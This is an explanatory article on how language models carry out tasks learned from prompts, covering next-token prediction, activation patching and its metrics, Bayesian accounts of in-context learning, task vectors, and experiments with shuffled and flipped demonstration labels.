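# Next-token prediction and learned task execution in language models

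## What next-token prediction, task execution and activation patching mean

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce long answers by repeatedly picking a token using these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. The same models translate, write software and prove theorems, and they can pick up a small task from a couple of examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model answers "slow" without being told to give opposites.

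Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network between that prompt and that word. The network may continue a familiar string of words, or it may make a certain kind of word more likely. It may also form an internal representation of the task, "give the opposite", and apply it to "fast". A task here is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as word to antonym or country to capital. Task execution means computing an answer by applying an internally represented task to the input. All of these routes end in a next-token prediction, so researchers cannot tell from the answer "slow" which route the network took. Much of the evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run of the model into another and observe how the answer changes.

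### How a model arrives at a probability for "slow"

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write f(p) for the next-token distribution that a model f assigns to a prompt p, and f(p)[y] for the probability of one token y. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

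P(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Adding 2 to the logit of "slow" multiplies its odds against the rest of the vocabulary by about 7.4, because softmax exponentiates logits. The resulting change in probability can be large or tiny, depending on how probable "slow" was before.

Developers set the network's weights by training it on a very large body of text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard objective, the cross-entropy loss, which adds up −log p(x_k | x_1 … x_(k−1)) over every token x_k in the training text. If the next token is "slow", a model that gave it a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.06 has a loss of 2.81. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually followed, not on the steps by which it computed them, and much of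 the later argument depends on this.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Todd and colleagues write the update at the last position as

h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l + Σ_j a_lj

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, and m_l is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Each a_lj is the output of one attention head, which compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, weights the earlier ones accordingly, and copies a mixture of their contents to the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into the next-token distribution.

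The example prompt ends with an arrow token. The residual stream at that position starts as a vector for the arrow alone, with no information about "fast" or the pairs before it. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything the model uses from the rest of the prompt must reach the final arrow through them. They might bring individual words, a bias towards adjectives, or a representation of "opposite".

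### Learning from the prompt

The example is a case of in-context learning, in which a model performs a task that the prompt shows or describes, with no change to its weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes this as a shift in learning from slow parameter updates to "a fast computation implemented by network dynamics". The pairs "hot → cold" and "big → small" are demonstrations, and "fast" is the query, the new input that the model must answer.

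Experiments on in-context learning need some prompts that don't show the task's rule. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query, such as "fast →", which might continue with "food" or "car" as easily as with "slow". A shuffled-label prompt keeps the arrows and adjectives of the demonstrations but pairs the inputs with the wrong outputs, as in "hot → small, big → cold, fast →", so the pairs no longer show the rule.

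Models can still answer many queries correctly when the labels in the demonstrations are shuffled. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on six simple tasks including antonyms, using only queries that it answered correctly after ten correctly labelled demonstrations. It answered 5.5% of those queries correctly from zero-shot prompts and 39.1% from shuffled-label prompts. For the much larger Llama 2 (70B), the figures were 8.2% and 52.3%. Some of the gain presumably comes from seeing the format and the kind of word wanted. Some may come from guessing the task despite the wrong labels, which earlier work had found to be possible. So when an intervention makes a model succeed on a zero-shot prompt, it may have supplied the rule, the format and kind of output, or all of these. Success on a shuffled-label prompt is more specific evidence that the intervention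 supplied the rule.

### Three accounts of the answer

On the continuation account, the model has learned which words tend to follow which, and "slow" is a likely next word after "hot", "cold", "big", "small" and "fast" because lists of opposites are common in text such as vocabulary exercises. The simplest version of this account, in which the model only copies from the prompt, fails on this example. Many transformers contain induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy whatever came after them. The earlier arrows came before "cold" and "small", so copying would produce one of those words. To explain "slow", the account also needs learned associations between particular words, above all between "fast" and "slow".

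A second possibility is that the demonstrations raise the logits of short, common adjectives in general, because these resemble "cold" and "small". Separately, "fast" raises the logits of words that often occur near it. Both effects raise the logit of "slow", which ends up highest without any part of the network representing the relation between "hot" and "cold". Anyone who favors this account has to explain why "slow" gets a higher logit than "quick", which is also a short adjective and also close to "fast".

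*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) states the task account as the hypothesis that the model first computes a latent representation of the task that the demonstrations specify, then applies it to the query. Researchers have looked for such a representation in whole hidden states, which they call task vectors, and in the summed average outputs of selected attention heads, which they call function vectors. If the representation exists, it should depend little on the words in the demonstrations, and the same one should work for "fast", "tall" and "early".

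These accounts can be true at the same time. A network could represent the task and also make adjectives more likely, and it could rely on association for common pairs but use a rule for rare ones. Experiments therefore need to measure how much each mechanism contributes in a given model on stated prompts.

### The dispute over "just a next-token predictor"

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) disputes the claim that predicting the next token is all a language model does. It quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who called this "an engineering fact" and found it noteworthy that next-token prediction suffices for solving reasoning problems the model has not met before. The paper points out that, at the lowest level of description, a model only multiplies arrays of numbers and is not even a token predictor. Anyone who calls it a token predictor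 has already accepted that a higher-level description explains something the arithmetic does not, and needs a reason for stopping at that level. The paper also compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first gives bad advice about whisking eggs. A defender of the phrase could correctly answer that the training data differ, but that explanation relies on more than the training objective.

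The argument resumed in 2026, when Kelsey Piper objected to the phrase in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* because text prediction is only the first stage of training. Piper gave GPT-2, a small early model with no further training, the prompt "who was the president in 1880", and it continued the sentence with made-up history. Chatbots answer the question because developers train them further to follow instructions and give responses that people approve of. A reader replied under the article that models remain next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training merely shifts the distribution over tokens. The reader is right about the output, since a chatbot also produces one such distribution after another.

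Scott Alexander answered this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) without relying on the later stages of training. The essay describes nested processes of optimisation. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, and the genome builds a brain that, according to a leading theory in neuroscience, learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. But a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction or the next sensation. Similarly, companies built models by training them to predict tokens, but this does not mean that the models' internal steps resemble looking up which token usually comes next. Alexander argues that calling a model a mere token predictor confuses the level of the optimising process with the level of the mechanism it built.

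Alexander's best evidence is a study by interpretability researchers at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally a next-token task. The model represents positions along the line as points on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and it compares quantities by rotating such curves. Training for prediction produced something closer to measuring than to a table of which tokens often follow which. Alexander's broader remark, that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model", is more conjectural. The point about levels also applies to task execution, since the training objective is no more evidence that a model executes tasks than that it merely continues surface patterns.

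Several authors now describe this using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level which representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level how a physical system carries these out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places next-token prediction at the computational level. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) concludes that "pattern matching" describes a model's task reasonably accurately but gives almost no information about its algorithm. Kelly compares the phrase to calling a river gravity acting on water, which is correct but doesn't explain the shape of the drainage system. In the "fast →" example, the problem is to assign a high probability to the right next token, the three accounts of "slow" are rival algorithms for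 solving it, and the heads and vectors that take part belong to the implementation.

Knowing the objective is still useful, because it affects behaviour even where a model follows some procedure. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. GPT-4 also decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a probable sentence and in 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. A perfect procedure for counting or decoding would show no such difference. A theory of task execution therefore has to allow for imperfect execution that is biased towards likely text.

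### Why the objective leaves the algorithm open

Training small networks for prediction can produce different algorithms. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each sequence came from one of K chains with ten states each. The researchers varied K and the length of training, but kept the architecture and the objective fixed. They found four strategies. In two of them, the network predicted directly from counts in the sequence so far, either of how often each state had occurred or of how often each state had followed the present one. In the other two, it used one of these kinds of count to identify which of the K training chains had generated the sequence, then predicted from that chain's memorised probabilities.

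When trained on few chains, the networks ended up memorising, but with many they switched abruptly to counting transitions, which works on chains not seen in training. At intermediate numbers of chains, a single network first learned to count transitions and later gradually shifted to memorising, so the same data and objective produced different algorithms at different points in training. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already reported the four strategies.

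The internal circuits also differed. A network that counts transitions uses an induction head to find earlier occurrences of the current state and what followed them, so it doesn't need to represent which chain produced the sequence. A network that memorised the chains from their transitions builds an internal representation of the chain, which its later layers use to set the prediction. Both networks adapt to their context with fixed weights, but only the second does something like the task account of "slow". Gibson and colleagues add that under some architectural conditions the second kind of circuit can also generalise to new chains. Under those conditions, good performance on new chains would not show which circuit a network was using.

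In a better-known example, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same modular addition problems (sums that wrap around, as hours do) learned qualitatively different algorithms after small changes in their settings. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined trained networks that the earlier team had published and concluded, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that they implement the same algorithm. In the supposedly different networks, groups of first-layer neurons traced out the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. So prediction tasks sometimes push networks towards a common solution. The loss function does not determine whether this happens for antonyms in a large language model, so it has to be tested experimentally.

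### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

The simplest way to examine a model's activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from them. Researchers might collect the residual stream at the final arrow from many antonym prompts and many country-to-capital prompts, then train a probe to tell the two apart. If it succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information about the task. The model may not use that information, since the demonstrations for the two tasks contain different words, which would leave traces in the activations anyway. The activations from which a probe can read the task can also differ from those that induce the task when moved into another prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), vectors that induce a task came mainly from the colon just before an answer.

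Activation patching tests use directly, by intervening. In the running example it goes as follows.

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", and save one activation, for instance the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer.
2. Run the model on a target prompt, "hot → small, big → cold, tall →", and record the logits.
3. Run the target prompt again. At the same layer and position, overwrite the activation with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
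4. Compare the output of this patched run with the output of the untouched target run.

Researchers repeat the procedure over layers, positions and components to find where a patch has an effect.

The two prompts end in different queries. If both ended in "fast", an answer of "slow" would prove little, because the activation might have carried the finished answer across. On the continuation account, the saved activation holds information about particular words, so it should carry over "slow" or not help with "tall". If it holds a boost to adjectives, "short", "high" and "cold" should all become more likely. If it holds the task, the model should answer "short", and the same activation should produce "dark" when the target query is "light". Researchers call the result transfer when the patched model answers according to the source prompt's task.

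A single output of "short" does not rule out the boost to adjectives either, because the target prompt already contains "tall" and ordinary association could pick "short" from the boosted words. A better test uses a second source prompt that shows synonyms, "hot → warm, big → large, fast →". Its outputs are also adjectives, so a general boost should have much the same effect as before, but a task representation should now favour "high" over "short".

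#### Replacing and adding

Replacing an activation in step 3 discards whatever the target run had computed at that point. If researchers overwrite the whole residual stream at the final arrow, they erase any information about "tall" that earlier layers had moved there, and later heads must copy it again from the position of "tall". Researchers can also replace the output of a single head, which changes only one term in the sum for h_l.

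Adding a vector v, by contrast, keeps the existing content, and the new state is h_l + v. The vector is often an average over many prompts, so that the details of particular queries average out and what the prompts have in common remains. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes such averages for single heads, which researchers insert into shuffled-label prompts to measure how far each head restores the right answer. A drawback of addition is that the sum may lie outside the range of states the model normally produces.

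#### Sufficient and necessary

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. Copying an activation from a prompt with correct demonstrations into one with shuffled labels tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the shuffled-label prompt into the correct one tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it.

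Restoring a head and damaging it can give very different results. Suppose two heads each carry the rule to the final arrow, and either is enough. Restoring one head in the shuffled-label run brings back "short", but damaging one in the intact run changes nothing, because the other still works. Now suppose the model needs both heads. Restoring only one doesn't bring back the answer, and damaging either one breaks it. Real models do contain redundant heads, including backup heads that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect, so a head can look less important than it is.

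"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. The source and target prompts above share the arrows, the English language and the adjectives, so patching will not detect the components that handle these, even though the model needs those components to answer.

The way researchers corrupt the target prompt also matters. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's vector. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". On intact sentences, the heads that copy the right name gave it 58% of their attention on average. After noise was added, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one, which suggests that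 the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. After word swaps, the heads' attention kept the same pattern with the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible. A shuffled-label prompt does consist of ordinary words in a consistent format, though its wrong pairings make it odd text.

#### Measuring the effect

The obvious measure is the change in the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda mostly prefer the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. They scale it so that 0 means no improvement over the target run and 1 means full recovery:

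effect = (LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_reference − LD_target)

The reference is an intact run that answers the target's query correctly, in this case "hot → cold, big → small, tall →". The numbers in the following table are invented. For simplicity, all words other than "short" and "high" together count as one word with a logit of 7.

| Run | Logit of "short" | Logit of "high" | Logit difference | Effect | Probability of "short" |
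|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Target, untouched | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Target with patch A | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Target with patch B | 7 | 8 | −1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Target with patch C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

Patch A raises "short" and lowers "high", as the task account predicts. Patch B adds 2 to the logits of both adjectives, so the logit difference doesn't change and "high" stays ahead. The probability of "short" still more than doubles, which could look like a partial success. Zhang and Nanda make the same point with a head that boosts every name in the vocabulary. Such a head raises the probability of "Mary" without helping the model choose between Mary and John, and its effect cancels out in the logit difference.

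Patch C shows a weakness of the logit difference. It scores 0.2 even though it only lowers the logit for "high" and leaves the logit for "short" unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that damages the model indiscriminately can produce this result, because the unpatched target run gives the wrong answer a higher logit and damage shrinks the gap. They advise checking the individual logits. Comparing only "short" with "high" would also miss a late-layer patch that raised "slow", the answer to the source query, far above everything else.

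Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the spoiled prompt had already reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03. Such a head could lower it by 0.03 at most, and one went undetected for this reason. When the whole output matters, researchers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one complete next-token distribution is from another, though it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

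Even a clean result on a good measure can have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for several results before crediting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. For "fast →", it is easier to rule out an explanation than to establish one. Suppose a patch yields "short" for "tall" and "dark" for "light", but favours synonyms when the demonstrations show synonyms. This would be hard to explain by continuation or by a boost to adjectives, but it wouldn't show how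 the later layers get from the representation to the word.

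## Why training on text prediction can produce task inference

Much text depends on something it never states, such as the kind of document it belongs to. A model that infers this hidden factor from the earlier words can predict the later ones better. Training on prediction can therefore favor such inference, though it doesn't dictate an algorithm. Xie, Liang and colleagues based a theory of in-context learning on this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They were the first to do so, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023).

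Their example is a short biography, which typically gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that has recognised a biography can expect a nationality after a name. When GPT-3 receives the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", it assigns the highest probability to "Polish". On this theory, the model uses the two completed lines to infer the same hidden factor that it learned to infer from biographies.

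### The best prediction when the task is hidden

Suppose each stretch of text comes from one of several hidden tasks. Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query, y for a possible answer and t for a task. The best possible prediction is then

p(y | x, S) = Σ_t p(t | S) · p(y | x, t)

Here p(t | S) is the posterior, the probability of task t given the demonstrations S, and p(y | x, t) is the probability of answer y to query x if the task is t. This version ignores any evidence the query itself gives about the task. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true ones, so training pushes the output towards this sum.

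Suppose there are only two possible tasks, antonyms and synonyms, and they are equally likely beforehand. Each observed answer has a probability of 0.6 under the antonym task and 0.02 under the synonym task. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds of antonyms by 0.6/0.02 = 30. After "hot → cold", the odds are 30 to 1, and the posterior for antonyms is 30/31, or about 0.968. After "big → small", the odds are 900 to 1, and the posterior is about 0.999. If "slow" has the same two probabilities as an answer to "fast", the formula gives the following predictions.

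| Demonstrations seen | Posterior for antonyms | Probability of "slow" | Loss if "slow" follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.310 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.968 | 0.581 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.51 |

A model that predicted from the antonym task alone would have a loss of 0.51 on every answer. A model that has to infer the task has an extra loss of 0.66 on the first answer, 0.03 on the second and 0.001 on the third. A model that never inferred it would have the extra 0.66 on every answer. For the model that infers the task, the total extra loss can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however long the list, because the mixture gives any list of answers at least half the probability that the antonym task alone gives it. With N equally likely tasks, the limit is ln N. The survey reports a bound of the same form for a more general case, in which the error is at most log(N) divided by the length of the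 context.

The same calculation applies to shuffled labels. If "hot → small" is equally improbable under both tasks, the posterior stays at 0.5. But the inputs are also evidence, since a list of adjectives makes the country-to-capital task unlikely however the labels are paired. Xie and colleagues prove that information in the inputs can reduce errors, which may explain some of the correct answers models give after shuffled demonstrations.

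### From documents to prompts

Prompts don't look like the text a model was trained on. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation and almost never by "Mahatma Gandhi", but a prompt that lists people and their nationalities can put the two side by side. Most of the theory is about why a model can infer the task despite this mismatch.

Xie and colleagues represent each kind of document, or concept, as a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unobserved state changes and emits a token at each step. After n demonstrations, a wrong concept's likelihood relative to the right one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If r is negative, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. Tokens within a demonstration lower r, while the unnatural joins between demonstrations can raise it by a limited amount. If the tokens lower r by more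 than the joins raise it for every wrong concept, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as n grows. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence per join. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was in it.

To test this on real networks, the researchers generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent kind of network, both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or when its transitions were random. It also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training, so these networks could identify a familiar task but couldn't learn a new one.

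The training loss didn't determine how well a network learned in context. In one comparison, an LSTM had a slightly worse loss on held-out text than a 12-layer transformer (1.35 against 1.33), but it answered 96% of queries correctly, while the transformer answered 81% correctly.

### What the formula leaves open

A network can produce the output the formula specifies without having separate parts that compute p(t | S) and p(y | x, t). For example, suppose a six-sided die has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. After n rolls, of which n_a showed face a, the exact Bayesian probability that the next roll shows a is (n_a + 1)/(n + 6). A network could match the formula exactly by keeping six counts, without computing how likely each bias is. The counts are just a summary of the recent text, though one could also call them a representation of the task.

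*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks trained on mixtures of tasks learned one of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor has a prior over the whole distribution from which those tasks came. The Bayesian account therefore fits both kinds of network that Gibson and colleagues found, those that counted transitions and those that identified the chain. Memorised chains give good predictions as soon as the network has enough evidence to identify the chain, whereas predictions from counts improve more gradually as the sequence gets longer.

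The hidden tasks may also differ from the ones people would name. In Xie and colleagues' example, the hidden concept is the biography, and "name to nationality" is one part of it. A language model might likewise infer a vocabulary exercise from "hot → cold" and have no separate variable for antonyms.

Real models also depart from exact Bayesian inference. If demonstrations are independent, the formula gives the same posterior in any order, but reordering four demonstrations changed the accuracy of one of Xie and colleagues' transformers by 10–40%. Some of this effect could occur even with exact Bayesian inference, because the joins between demonstrations matter in their setting. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models also violate the martingale property, which requires that when the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions do not drift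 on average as it generates more data from them. The formula gives a good reason to expect task inference in trained models, but it is at best an approximate description of what they do.

### Finding the posterior inside small networks

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that task vectors appear even in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data. With such data, researchers know every task and can calculate the exact posterior. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained networks on rolls of biased dice, six-state Markov chains and linear regression problems. In the first experiments, each network had only three tasks, such as three dice, and had to infer which one generated each sequence.

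For each task, the researchers averaged the hidden states from late in the sequence and subtracted the mean over tasks. They call the results task vectors, though each is an average over many sequences, not a single state moved between prompts. The three vectors form the corners of a triangle. In the middle layers, a hidden state is approximately the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the current token, and a weighted mix of the three task vectors. The weights track the posterior, and in the Markov network they accounted for 98% of the variation in the exact posterior, compared with 16% when the researchers used random vectors of the same length instead.

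To test whether later layers use these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them with randomly chosen ones and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If the new weights are half chain A and half chain B, the output should be an equal mixture of the two chains' predictions. Replacing the weights reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output and the predicted mixture from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

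The Markov result is more informative about task execution than the dice result. A die has fixed probabilities, so steering towards it amounts to favouring certain tokens. In a Markov chain, the next state depends on the current one, and a fixed boost to certain tokens would not reproduce that dependence. The hidden states show where the network combines information about the task and the current token. In the first three layers of the Markov network, the effects of the two add up, and their interaction accounts for less than 2% of the variation they explain together. In the last two layers, it accounts for 42% and 51%. Yan and colleagues trace this to components that carry the next-token prediction, which in a Markov chain depends on both the task and the current token. In the dice network, where the next roll doesn't depend on the current one, the interaction never exceeds 1.3%.

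Several controls on the Markov network make other explanations less likely. Steering with random vectors lowered the divergence only from 0.231 to 0.223. When the researchers kept the plane of the triangle but assigned its corners to the wrong tasks, the divergence was 0.143 with two corners swapped and 0.198 with all three wrong, so the individual vectors matter as well as the plane they span. Predicting from only the most likely task gave a divergence of 0.092, worse than the 0.062 from steering with the full mixture, which suggests that the network blends tasks instead of using only one. A clustering method that received no task labels found nearly the same vectors. In this case, the tasks the network learned matched those the researchers had defined, though its training data contained only those three tasks.

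This description can fail even for a network that predicts well. Yan and colleagues trained another transformer on random tokens with a string of balanced brackets hidden among them. In such a string, the next bracket can depend on one much earlier. The network reached a nearly optimal loss, but its hidden states encoded the whole sequence of brackets so far instead of converging to a stable vector for the task plus a contribution from recent tokens.

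### Recognising known tasks and adapting to new ones

Large language models can follow some rules that they are unlikely to have seen in training, but Xie and colleagues' networks could not. Yan and colleagues found that one network can both recognise known tasks and adapt to new ones. In their training data, three common tasks made up 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks made up the rest. As in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, the network relied on memorised tasks when there were few rare tasks, and relied more on statistics of the current sequence when there were many.

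The cause was the small amount of data per rare task. When the researchers kept that amount fixed, the network still relied on known tasks when there were 256 rare ones. Wider networks needed more rare tasks before they switched.

There is a geometric reason why new tasks need different representations. Three centred task vectors span only a plane, while the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent directions. A hidden state confined to the plane can't describe every die. In networks trained on many rare tasks, the states for new tasks were indeed nearly perpendicular to the plane. Random directions in a space of 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so the stronger evidence comes from removing parts of the hidden state:

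| Part removed | Benefit of context lost on common tasks | Benefit of context lost on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task-vector plane, dice | 211% | 12% |
| Task-vector plane, Markov chains | 132% | 13% |
| Task-vector plane, regression | 84% | none |
| Separate subspace, dice | 4% | 96% |
| Separate subspace, Markov chains | 2% | 100% |
| Separate subspace, regression | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means the network predicted worse than it would have with no benefit from context. The researchers identified the separate subspace by searching for directions that mattered for rare tasks, then found that it carried running statistics of the sequence. Removing random directions caused a loss of at most 3%.

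Pretrained language models show a similar pattern. Yan and colleagues examined 12 open models with up to eight billion parameters. The hidden states moved towards the vector for a familiar task, such as antonyms, as demonstrations of it accumulated. On invented tasks, such as capitalising the last letter ("cat → caT"), the hidden states stayed mostly outside the space spanned by the familiar tasks' vectors. In another test, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas, and the weight on that persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. They did not intervene on the pretrained models, and no one can calculate the true posterior for ordinary text.

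*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention on Llama-3-8B. The researchers copied 73 of 4,096 hidden-state dimensions from a prompt with good demonstrations into one with corrupted demonstrations, which restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. But both prompts had the same query, and the researchers had chosen the dimensions using the vectors the model uses to score the correct answers. The copied dimensions may therefore have contained the answer rather than the task.

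### How task representations form during training

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tracked a small transformer as it learned to infer tasks. Each problem was a regression with 16 inputs, only four of which affected the output. There were four possible sets of relevant inputs, and the set in use was the hidden task. A network that has inferred the set needs only about four examples to work out how those inputs affect the output, while one that hasn't may need 16.

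Early in training, the hidden states for the four sets overlapped, and the network's errors resembled those of a general method that uses all 16 inputs. Then the states for one set moved apart from the others, and the network began to use a four-input regression for that set. Later the states for the remaining three sets separated, and the network switched to four-input regression for them too. In one of three repeat runs, the errors on all four sets fell at the same time.

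Han and colleagues also patched in the average activation for a different set. Halfway through training, swapping averages among the three unseparated sets had little effect, but an average from the other cluster sharply raised the error. By the end of training, the average from the right set lowered the error and an average from any other set raised it. The later layers had learned to apply different methods depending on the task representation. It makes sense that the representations and these methods developed together, since a task representation doesn't reduce the loss until later layers use it, and those layers can't adapt to the task without it.

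The network didn't always divide the tasks as its designers had. Another experiment used eight sets in two groups, and sets within a group shared some inputs. The network separated the groups but not the sets within them.

Han and colleagues then turned to pretrained models. They used tasks with similar inputs, such as finding the first noun or the first verb in a sentence, or applying AND or XOR to two binary numbers. For each hidden state just before the answer, they found the ten most similar states and guessed the task by majority vote among their tasks. They call the share of correct guesses task decodability. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters were generally more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. As OLMo-7B trained, decodability and accuracy rose together, though more gradually than in the small network.

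Some of this decodability could come from surface features, such as the mix of digits in the demonstrated answers. With random inputs, the answer is 1 a quarter of the time for AND, three quarters of the time for OR, and half the time for XOR, XNOR and a control task with random answers. This might partly explain why the model's states for XOR and XNOR overlapped with those for the control. Patching in average states for the right task raised accuracy by up to 14% on well-separated tasks and by only about 2% on poorly separated ones, though the patch could also have worked partly by shifting the mix of digits.

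Further training and extra prompting of Llama-3.1-8B help to distinguish identifying a task from carrying it out:

| Condition | Decodability, word tasks | Accuracy, word tasks | Decodability, binary tasks | Accuracy, binary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers trained further | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers trained further | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
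| Extra prompting | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Training the early layers improved both decodability and accuracy. Training the last ten layers couldn't change decodability, because the researchers measured it in earlier layers, but accuracy on the binary tasks rose by 40 percentage points. With extra prompting, a simple classifier could identify the word task from the hidden state 97% of the time, but the model answered only about a third of the queries correctly.

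## What a model's answers alone can show

In many experiments on in-context learning, researchers only change the prompt and record the model's answers. They don't need access to the network's activations, as they would to find a task in a hidden state.

In the best-known of these experiments, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 demonstrations, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". They then replaced each label with one picked at random from the possible labels. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Random labels lowered scores by at most about five points, and by an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

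Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3–16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5–16 points when the model's answer was the label it gave the highest probability given the input. Min and colleagues concluded that models use demonstrations mainly to learn the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, and hardly use the pairing of inputs with labels.

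Some of the small drops are uninformative, because several models scored barely above chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels. GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points when every label was wrong. Still, the overall result fits the Bayesian account, in which demonstrations help a model identify a task it has already learned. It doesn't show that models can't learn from the pairings, because random labels follow no consistent rule for a model to learn.

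### Labels that show the opposite rule

Flipped labels follow a consistent rule. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one is labeled "positive", a model can either follow the demonstrations or go by the usual meaning of the words. Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped ones should score below 50%.

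The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. That GPT-3 model was the largest that Min and colleagues tested, so the two studies are compatible, because random labels did little harm to models that later proved poor at following a reversed rule.

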